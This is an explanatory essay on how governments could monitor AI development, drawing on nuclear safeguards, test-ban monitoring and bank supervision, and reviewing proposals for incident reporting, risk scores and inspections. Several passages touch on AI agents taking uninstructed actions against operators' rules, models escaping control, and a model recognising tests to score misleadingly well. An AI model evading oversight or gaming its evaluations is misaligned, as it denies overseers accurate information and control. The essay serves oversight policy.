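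Inspectors missed Iraq's uranium enrichment work because routine inspections covered only declared material, not because of measurement error. Iraq had declared only a small stock, and as late as November 1990 inspectors confirmed that its reactor fuel was in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment with undeclared equipment, partly in other buildings of a research centre that the inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and that June they photographed lorries carrying the equipment away.

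### Evidence the IAEA added after Iraq

In the 1990s, the IAEA began looking for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles they pick up, which are too small to see. These can show how highly someone has enriched uranium or when they separated plutonium. The agency also studies satellite images, scientific papers, news and trade data. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries declare more of their nuclear research and manufacturing, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice.

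Samples had already exposed a false declaration in North Korea. In 1992 the country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. North Korea refused access to the stores and announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA therefore knew the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it left out.

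The wider evidence can still miss a large project. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that Syria had never declared to the IAEA. Inspectors later found uranium particles there, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Syria had not accepted the Additional Protocol. Satellites had passed over the site for years, but analysts need to know where to look in order to find a hidden project in satellite images.

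The IAEA weighs all its evidence about a country together and words its conclusion according to the access it had. For a country with just the basic safeguards agreement, it can conclude only that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the Additional Protocol is also in force and a full evaluation finds no sign of undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In recent years it has drawn this broader conclusion for more than 70 countries. The conclusion is an expert judgement, and the agency publishes no probability with it.

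An AI monitor could make the same distinction by reporting either that a company's declared clusters match its records or that a wider search found no undeclared ones. But the second conclusion is much harder to reach for AI than for nuclear material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given model requires. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, but a chip keeps no trace of past calculations unless someone saves a log. Anyone who obtains a trained model can also copy it as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium.

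AI monitors may also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country would need time to turn it into a weapon. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the AI Act's training threshold in twelve days, so a monthly count might come too late.

### How monitors confirmed North Korea's 2013 test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already operates most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations.

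| Sensor | Planned stations | What it detects | North Korea's test in February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground | 94 stations detected the explosion |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air | Two stations detected it |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | No reported detection |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases | A station in Japan detected xenon after 55 days |

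On 12 February 2013, the seismic stations located an event of magnitude 4.9 near the site of North Korea's earlier tests. Member states had the first data in little more than an hour. The wave pattern helps scientists distinguish an explosion, which pushes rock outward in all directions, from an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other. It doesn't show whether an explosion was nuclear. Few people doubted that this one was, because a conventional explosion of that size would have taken thousands of tonnes of explosives, and North Korea announced a nuclear test the same day.

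In April, a station about 1,000 kilometres away provided physical confirmation by detecting two forms of radioactive xenon gas. One loses half its radioactivity in about five days and the other in about twelve, so the ratio between them shows roughly how long ago the nuclear reaction took place. The ratio fitted an explosion more than 50 days earlier, and weather models showed that the gas could have come from the test site. Reactors and producers of medical isotopes also release xenon, so the gas would have been much less convincing without a seismic record of when and where the explosion happened.

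Such confirmation may never come. The network detected no xenon from North Korea's 2009 test, probably because the rock trapped the gas. The absence of xenon was therefore only weak evidence that the explosion was not nuclear.

AI monitors could divide the work in a similar way, for instance by using electricity data to find a site and an audit to find out what it does. However, they would have far fewer known cases to learn from. Seismologists can calibrate their instruments using more than 2,000 past nuclear tests and the earthquakes that happen every day, but hardly any hidden AI clusters have been confirmed. A bomb also releases its energy all at once, while the operator of a training run can slow it down or divide it among several sites.

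A wait of 55 days would also be a bigger problem in AI. The 30 major model releases in Andrews and Farboodi's bond study came about every five weeks on average. Another model might be on the market before a monitor had confirmed what the last one could do.

### Do market prices tell bank examiners anything new?

Bank supervision is the closest precedent for using market data. American examiners inspect large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) about once a year. In the 1990s they gave each company a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. Between visits they relied mainly on quarterly reports, while investors traded many of these companies' shares and bonds every day.

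Prices might therefore reveal trouble before the next inspection. But examiners see confidential records that investors don't, and investors who expect the government to rescue a bank have less reason to watch its risks. Furlong and Williams, in *Financial Market Signals and Banking Supervision*, point out that with such a safety net, a bank's share price can even rise when the bank takes more risk, because shareholders would keep the gains while others would bear part of the losses.

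*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) tested whether examiners or investors knew more about large American bank holding companies. It compared examiners' confidential ratings with bond ratings and stock-market indicators, such as unusual share returns and changes in large shareholdings. It then tested which assessments best predicted later changes in the companies' performance, including their bad loans, capital and profits.

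Examiners and bond-rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other forecast changes. The examiners' ratings and the stock-market indicators were not closely related. Examiners generally predicted future performance less accurately than either market did, except when their rating came from a recent inspection. A working paper with the same title, Berger, Davies and Flannery (1998), had made the stronger claim that examiners were "much less accurate overall". This is a good reason to use market data between inspections, but it doesn't show that prices could replace inspections.

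In *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?*, Krainer and Lopez found that share prices and bond yields began to move nine to twelve months before a company's rating changed. Before a downgrade, a company's bond yields rose about one percentage point more than those of comparable bonds. But the study looked back at companies whose ratings were already known, while a supervisor has to work out beforehand which price changes matter.

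Krainer and Lopez (2008), in *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring*, ran that harder test on inspections from the 1990s. Their basic model predicted each rating from data that examiners already had, such as the previous rating, bad loans, profits and capital. A second model added share returns and bond yields:

predicted condition = weighted examiners' data from two quarters earlier + weighted market data from one quarter earlier

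The models used weights estimated from four quarters of data at a time to forecast the ratings that followed. A forecast counted as a warning when it was at least one full grade worse than the current rating. Of the 2,878 inspections, 331 ended in a downgrade.

| Time before the inspection | Correct warnings, examiners' data only | Correct warnings, market data added | Additional correct warnings to additional false alarms |
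|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 68% of 31 | 57% of 37 | 11 to 25 |
| Nine months | 83% of 30 | 77% of 39 | 19 to 17 |
| Six months | 90% of 40 | 87% of 63 | 6 to 5 |
| Three months | 91% of 45 | 83% of 65 | 5 to 3 |

The market data identified some downgrades that the basic model missed, but they did not make the warnings more accurate overall. The last column compares the additional downgrades identified with the additional false alarms. It seems to use a looser definition of a warning, because its 25 additional false alarms are more than the total of about 16 that the second model gave a year ahead.

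About 11% of the companies that the basic model expected to keep their rating were downgraded anyway. An additional market warning multiplied the odds of a downgrade by about 3.5 a year ahead and by about 15 three months ahead (these are the likelihood ratios). Such warnings were useful evidence, but few companies had them. Even three months ahead, the model with market data correctly flagged only about 54 of the 331 downgrades, compared with about 41 for the basic model.

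Whether the extra warnings are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In their earlier article, Krainer and Lopez found that forecasts made a year ahead gave one additional correct warning for every four additional false alarms. They thought that catching one more downgrade early could be worth four unnecessary inspections. For AI, four unnecessary audits at the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost about $1.2 million to $2.4 million. A regulator might accept that expense to catch a serious danger, but would find it harder to justify shutting down four data centres unnecessarily.

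Krainer and Lopez also found that bond yields were most informative about companies close to default, while share prices were more informative about healthier ones, so the two sources complemented each other. Their data end in 1998, so they can't show how well the method would have worked before the 2008 financial crisis.

### A newer early-warning system and its false alarms

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complex method tried at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. A trader can exchange euros for yen directly, or buy dollars first and then exchange those for yen. Both routes should give almost the same price, so large fluctuations in the gap between them suggest that the market is working badly. The BIS team trained a neural network on more than 100 daily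 series, including exchange rates, bond yields and volatility measures, to forecast these fluctuations 60 business days ahead.

In tests on data from 2021 to 2024, the network's errors were slightly larger than those of a simple model that mostly projected current conditions forward, including on ten dates of known market stress. The network did better at predicting the direction of change. Its forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in the later figures, and they rose before the banking turmoil of March 2023. But it missed the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, a shock from outside the financial system, even though its training data covered that period.

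Aquilina and colleagues think a user can be reasonably confident that trouble will follow when the network predicts it, but they give no false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that older early-warning systems often had high false-alarm rates. Two BIS economists, in a summary published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), describe another BIS model that did beat simple methods, reducing a standard measure of error in forecasts of severe currency-market stress by up to 27%. The advantage of complex models therefore seems to depend on what they predict.

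The BIS team also used the network to direct a search of the news. They gave a language model about 1,000 articles from July 2023 and told it which market data the network was giving unusual weight to. The model listed three risks, the first of which was related to the turmoil in the US Treasury market that October. This is a single example chosen after the event, but a monitor could sensibly use a weak market signal in this way to decide which documents to read or which company to question first.

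### When a regulator's reaction spoils the signal

A price can become less informative because a regulator uses it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses this problem. If traders expect the regulator to help a weak company, they will pay more for its shares, and the price will no longer show how weak the company is. In a post about the research, Goldstein (2008) gives company boards as another example, since many people believe that a low share price prompts boards to replace the chief executive.

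Suppose a regulator wants to intervene in any company whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $90. Intervening, for example by replacing bad managers, would add $20 to the value of each share. Traders know every company's true condition.

| Share value without help | Does the company need intervention? | Price if traders expect no intervention | Price if traders expect intervention where needed | Examiner's estimate, accurate to within $5 |
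|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | Yes | $70 | $90 | $65 to $75 |
| $80 | Yes | $80 | $100 | $75 to $85 |
| $90 | No | $90 | $90 | $85 to $95 |
| $100 | No | $100 | $100 | $95 to $105 |

A regulator can identify every weak company from its price if traders don't expect intervention. Once they do, a price of $100 could belong to a healthy company or to one that would be worth $80 without help, so a regulator that looks only at the price can't tell which companies need intervention.

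The regulator can solve this by examining the companies itself. In the example, its estimate of a company's unaided value is never wrong by more than $5, so it can't confuse an $80 company with a $100 one. The examination puts the weak company's unaided value between $75 and $85, and the $100 price then narrows it to exactly $80.

This works as long as the examiner's error is less than $10, half the amount the intervention adds. If the error could be as much as $15, an estimate of $90 would fit both companies. Bond and colleagues call the two kinds of information complementary. An earlier version of their paper, *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2006), finds that the method depends critically on the gap between what the market knows and what the regulator knows. Regulators with poor information of their own are therefore the least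 able to rely on prices, even though they would most like to.

Intervention might also discourage people from looking for problems. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009), a preliminary paper, argues that intervention may give speculators less reason to trade on what they know. For example, a speculator who discovers that a $95 share is really worth $80 can bet on a fall and make $15. If the regulator then steps in and raises the value to $100, the speculator loses $5 despite being right about the company.

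Many actions an AI regulator might take, such as delaying the release of a model, would lower a company's share price. If the regulator bases these actions on the share price, traders can cause a delay by expecting one. Suppose the regulator orders a delay whenever the price falls below $90, and a delay reduces the value of each share by $20. Shares worth $95 without a delay could trade at $95, and the regulator would not act. But if traders expect a delay, they will pay only $75, which triggers it. The regulator could avoid this by treating the price drop as a reason to test the model, and delaying the release only if the tests find a problem.

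### Capability has no balance sheet

Bank examiners measure capital and losses in dollars, and researchers can check a bank's rating against the bad loans that appear later. AI developers also keep financial accounts, but these don't show what a model can do or how much harm it could cause. Researchers could test whether share prices predict a developer's revenue. They can't yet test whether prices predict danger, because there is no agreed measure of danger and no record of outcomes.

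Market data also covered most of the American banking system by size. About 26% of bank holding companies were publicly owned in 1998, but they held about 85% of the assets, according to *Forecasting Bank Supervisory Ratings using Securities Market Information* (Krainer and Lopez, 2003). A leading AI developer without traded shares or bonds would leave a much larger gap in coverage than a small local bank.

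An annual inspection would also go out of date faster in AI than in banking. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as press reports of METR's latest figures suggest, it grows about tenfold between annual inspections. Banks usually change more slowly, yet bank examiners still lost their advantage over the market as their inspections aged. The Federal Reserve keeps examiners at the largest and most complex banking organisations year-round, and a regulator that wanted to supervise AI developers this way would probably need to do the same.

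## Who would run such a system, and who would see the data?

Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, but nobody has a comparable right to all six kinds of evidence about AI. In the United States, regulators, utilities, state officials and companies each hold part of that evidence. Anyone who wanted to run a system that combines it would have to work from public sources, get new laws passed or persuade these groups to share their data.

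### What governments have now

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over developers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives notice of models above the AI Act's training threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents about a model, evaluate the model and fine a developer that refuses. It also collects energy reports from data centres, but under a different law that sets its own limits on how the data can be used. The Commission has no register of AI chips.

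The British AI Security Institute can't compel any developer to submit a model. Its first trends report, published in December 2025, covered research on more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

The American testing centre, CAISI, is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) and by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), also reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An Albanian summary of the story, *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë në Shtëpinë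 e Bardhë*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but outsiders can't use findings that it doesn't publish.

President Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The Associated Press account mentions no new power to demand data from companies. With an intelligence chief in charge, the force could probably draw on classified evidence but would find it harder to publish its conclusions.

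On 16 October, CAISSI's parent institute and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Shared definitions would let a monitor compare reports from different companies, but the practices don't require anyone to send one.

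Congress could create such a duty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

Even less is in place between governments. In September the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The two countries can use an incident channel to warn each other, but not to count each other's chips.

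The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, compared 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows how many had "relatively stable arrangements" for four tasks.

| Task | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risk signals | 16 |
| Sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Registering and auditing AI systems | 6 |
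| Reporting incidents and near-misses | 6 |

The 16 countries in the first row may not have anything like plural monitoring. A country could qualify by giving an official body the job of monitoring AI risks, publishing a risk report and issuing warnings, even if it had no data on chips, electricity or prices. Registration meant a list of AI systems or algorithms, not chips. The World Internet Conference also warns that its researchers may have missed arrangements that a country doesn't publicise.

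### Four ways to organise the work

A national clearing house could bring the evidence together in one office, or the agencies that already collect data could keep it and answer each other's questions. An international body could monitor AI development for many countries. Independent organisations such as Epoch AI already do some of this monitoring in public.

| Arrangement | What it could legally obtain today | What it would lack | Who would see the raw data |
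|---|---|---|---|
| National clearing house | Public records, data that other agencies may share, and whatever companies volunteer | In the United States, a general right to chip inventories, meter readings and unreleased models | Its own staff |
| Network of agencies | Each agency's existing records, such as export licences, trading positions and incident reports | Common names for companies and sites, a duty to answer queries, and anyone responsible for the whole picture | The agency that collected them |
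| International body | Reports from willing governments and companies | A treaty that grants access and inspections | International staff, and perhaps member governments |
| Independent trackers | Permits, satellite images, company filings, purchased data and tests of public models | Confidential records and any power to compel answers | The tracker's staff, and often the public |

A network would need the fewest new laws. For example, the CFTC, the American futures regulator, is allowed to give confidential data to another federal agency that requests it for its own legal work. An export-control office could ask whether any company with a large position in compute futures was missing from its list of known chip owners, and the CFTC could answer without handing over its whole file. But somebody would have to think of the question, and separate agencies could easily fail to connect their warnings,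 as OpenAI's teams did before the Hugging Face attack.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an international agency could grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes. The institutes would first evaluate models and share results, then agree on common standards, begin to monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. The early stages have partly happened, since the institutes have formed a network and run joint tests. The later stages depend on national rules, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order that Belfield expected to build on.

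Critics of the idea say that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield answers that training a frontier model still takes a huge amount of visible equipment, but concedes that this argument would be weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites. Both possibilities have since become more serious concerns.

Independent trackers can't compel anyone to answer, but they can publish without a government's permission, so they are a useful check on an official monitor, especially one that has stopped releasing its findings. The most practical arrangement for now seems to be a small clearing house that sends queries to existing agencies, with independent trackers publishing their own estimates.

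### Mehta's early-warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* makes a more detailed proposal. It deals with models that developers use internally, which most regulation covers poorly, and relies mainly on company reports, evaluations and audits. It doesn't use chip rents or electricity data.

In the first layer, a developer's own testers, contractors, independent researchers or government evaluators report to a national coordinator. Reports concern dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches or failures of a model's safety training. The coordinator judges how serious each report is and passes it to one of four expert groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and model theft or sabotage. Each group has a plan ready, such as cutting off network access, and can take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

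For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and CAISI assess them. Neither has the power to require reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. The system might have helped with the Hugging Face attack, but only if the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May had recognised them as a warning sign and reported them.

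The second layer decides how strict a model's safeguards should be, using three metrics. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. Mehta gives the example of Model X, an internal research agent with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper values, which gives developers a reason to disclose more. Model X's ECAR then rises to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts it in the top risk tier, above 5 × 10^25.

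Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. The coordinator multiplies each group's hours by weights for its independence and access, then adds up the results:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
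| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National testing institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | – | – | 588 |

In the example, the top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, and Model X is 412 short. A government institute with full access could make up the difference in 412 hours, while the developer's own team would need about 1,370.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model follows safety rules under pressure, such as hostile prompts or long tasks. The proposal describes what goes into the score but gives no exact formula. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so it may no longer change code that other systems use. Its developer also can't give it new users or tools until outsiders have evaluated it. A model that recognises the tests could get a misleadingly high score.

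A Capability Surge Index would track the whole sector by measuring how fast the combined ECAR of the leading developers' best models is rising, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would consider tightening everyone's safeguards and would have to explain its decision publicly.

Suppose the combined ECAR rises 50% in a quarter, from 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year after GPT-4, which is also roughly 50% a quarter. The index would therefore need a baseline, or ordinary growth would look like a permanent surge. Bank regulators avoid this problem with the measure that inspired the index by comparing lending with its long-term trend.

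Another problem is that the scores are relative. If a rival releases an agent that counts as twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's autonomy falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR halves, although Model X hasn't changed. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the sector, but a fixed scale would be safer for judging how much harm one model could do.

Developers would also have a reason to manipulate the scores. They could understate a model's reach or add hours of repetitive testing, much as banks have chosen favourable assumptions when calculating their own risks. Mehta would counter this by using standard scoring tables, publishing the developer's score beside the standard one, giving repeated tests less weight, and imposing audits and penalties. Developers might also hide progress to avoid stricter rules, so the rules would mostly follow recent averages and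 tighten gradually, though a dangerous test result could still trigger immediate action.

Nobody has tested the system, and the paper contains no experiments. Its access weights are placeholders and its thresholds are only illustrative. Mehta proposes exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model, to see whether the reporting route speeds up the response.

### From a signal to an action

A monitor that receives a warning should usually start with the cheapest step that could settle the question.

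| Step | Evidence that could justify it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company | One unexplained signal | Some staff time |
| Request records | A poor answer or a second independent signal | Legal work and some disclosure |
| Inspect the site or test the model | Records that conflict with other evidence | About $1 million, and a risk to trade secrets |
| Restrict the work temporarily | Direct evidence from an inspection, test or log | About $100 million a month for 50,000 H100s |

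The last figure is the rental value of the idle chips at $2.77 an hour. A simple rule shows why the evidence should get stronger as the steps become more expensive:

act if probability of a violation × harm prevented > cost of the action

Suppose the probability of a violation is 1%, and a jump in chip rents is three times as likely with a violation as without one. Seeing such a jump raises the probability to about 3%. If the violation would cause $500 million of harm, the expected harm is about $15 million, which justifies a $1 million inspection but not a $100 million shutdown. A second, independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability to 23% and the expected harm to $116 million. The expected harm would then exceed the cost of a shutdown, although inspecting first would still make sense unless the harm could occur within days.

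A market price is a poor trigger for a shutdown, because it can jump for unrelated reasons and traders who knew the rule could manipulate it. If the possible harm were $10 billion, even the 3% probability would seem to justify a shutdown, but the regulator could question the company and inspect the site for a small fraction of what a shutdown would cost.

Scher and colleagues describe similar steps in their draft treaty. A council of governments can ask for more information, order a challenge inspection or take no further action. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

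The treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and each visit to a false alarm would use one up. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, a satellite search flagged about 55, of which five contained a cluster. Twenty inspections chosen at random from the 55 would find about two of them. If inspectors visited only buildings with a second, independent signal, they would need about five visits to find two or three clusters, but would miss the other clusters. They could use the remaining 15 visits on buildings with only one signal to miss fewer clusters.

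### Keeping the data confidential

A developer's compute records could show its rivals what it is working on, and a list of sites and power connections could help an attacker. The data could also move markets, so an official who knew that a regulator was about to stop a large cluster could bet on share prices or chip rental prices before the announcement. American law already forbids federal employees to trade on confidential information from their work. A monitor could also ban its staff from owning AI shares, record who opens each file, and publish market-sensitive figures to everyone at a fixed time.

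Publishing totals instead of individual figures would protect companies only if enough of them reported. If four developers have 1 million chips between them and three have published their numbers, anyone can subtract to find the fourth. The CFTC publishes totals only for markets with at least 20 large traders. The same threshold would rule out most statistics on frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Publishing the data three months late would make it less useful to rivals and speculators, but also to anyone trying to follow fast-changing models. A monitor could publish chip totals late and send urgent safety findings immediately to the people who need to act on them.

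Secure computation allows several parties to calculate a result without revealing their data to each other. Suppose three companies have 50,000, 80,000 and 120,000 chips. The first splits its number into random pieces, such as 20,000, 45,000 and minus 15,000, and sends one piece to each of three separate computers. The others do the same. Each computer adds up the pieces it receives, and the three sums add up to 250,000. The computers' operators can't tell how many chips any company has unless they combine the pieces. But the method can't detect a company that enters a false number, so auditors would still have to check some of the original records.

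Belfield describes a related idea for data centres, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

Legal limits are also needed, because a government could otherwise use safety data for other purposes. Mehta proposes a law that would restrict what officials can use the reports for and punish other uses. Companies would submit evidence about their models' abilities and about security, but not model weights, customers' data or sensitive commercial details.

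International monitoring makes it harder to keep data confidential. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries would report the location, type, number and serial numbers of their clustered chips every 90 days. Its technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This would help those two countries trust the results, but other countries would have to reveal their AI infrastructure to both.

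### The case against a central monitor

The greatest worry is that the government running the monitor might abuse it. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies, force them to install back doors or punish those that had fallen out of favour. Mehta acknowledges that even a well-meant voluntary system could later pass to a hostile government. The proposed protections include an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, appeals to the courts, and a law that expires unless legislators renew it. These would help only if courts and legislators were willing to confront the government. Leaving data with separate agencies would also help, because an abusive official would need several offices to cooperate.

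Companies might also gain control of the monitor. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies they supervise, and an office without its own experts has to rely on what developers tell it. Requiring officials to wait before taking such jobs and keeping public records of private meetings would reduce the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies either produce the evaluations behind their safety claims or choose the firms that do. Such a body would still depend on developers for access.

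Small firms may struggle to pay for reports and tests that a large developer can easily afford. The usual answer is to apply the strictest rules only to the largest developers and give the others free software and simpler forms. That is reasonable while frontier models require enormous clusters, but the strictest rules would not cover a small developer that found a much more efficient method.

Finally, precise-looking scores might create false confidence. Mehta considers the objection that the metrics are estimates built on other estimates, and answers that a pilot would test and correct them. That is a good defence of the pilot, but it would not justify using the scores to declare a model safe or relax its safeguards until the coordinator had shown how often the scores were wrong.
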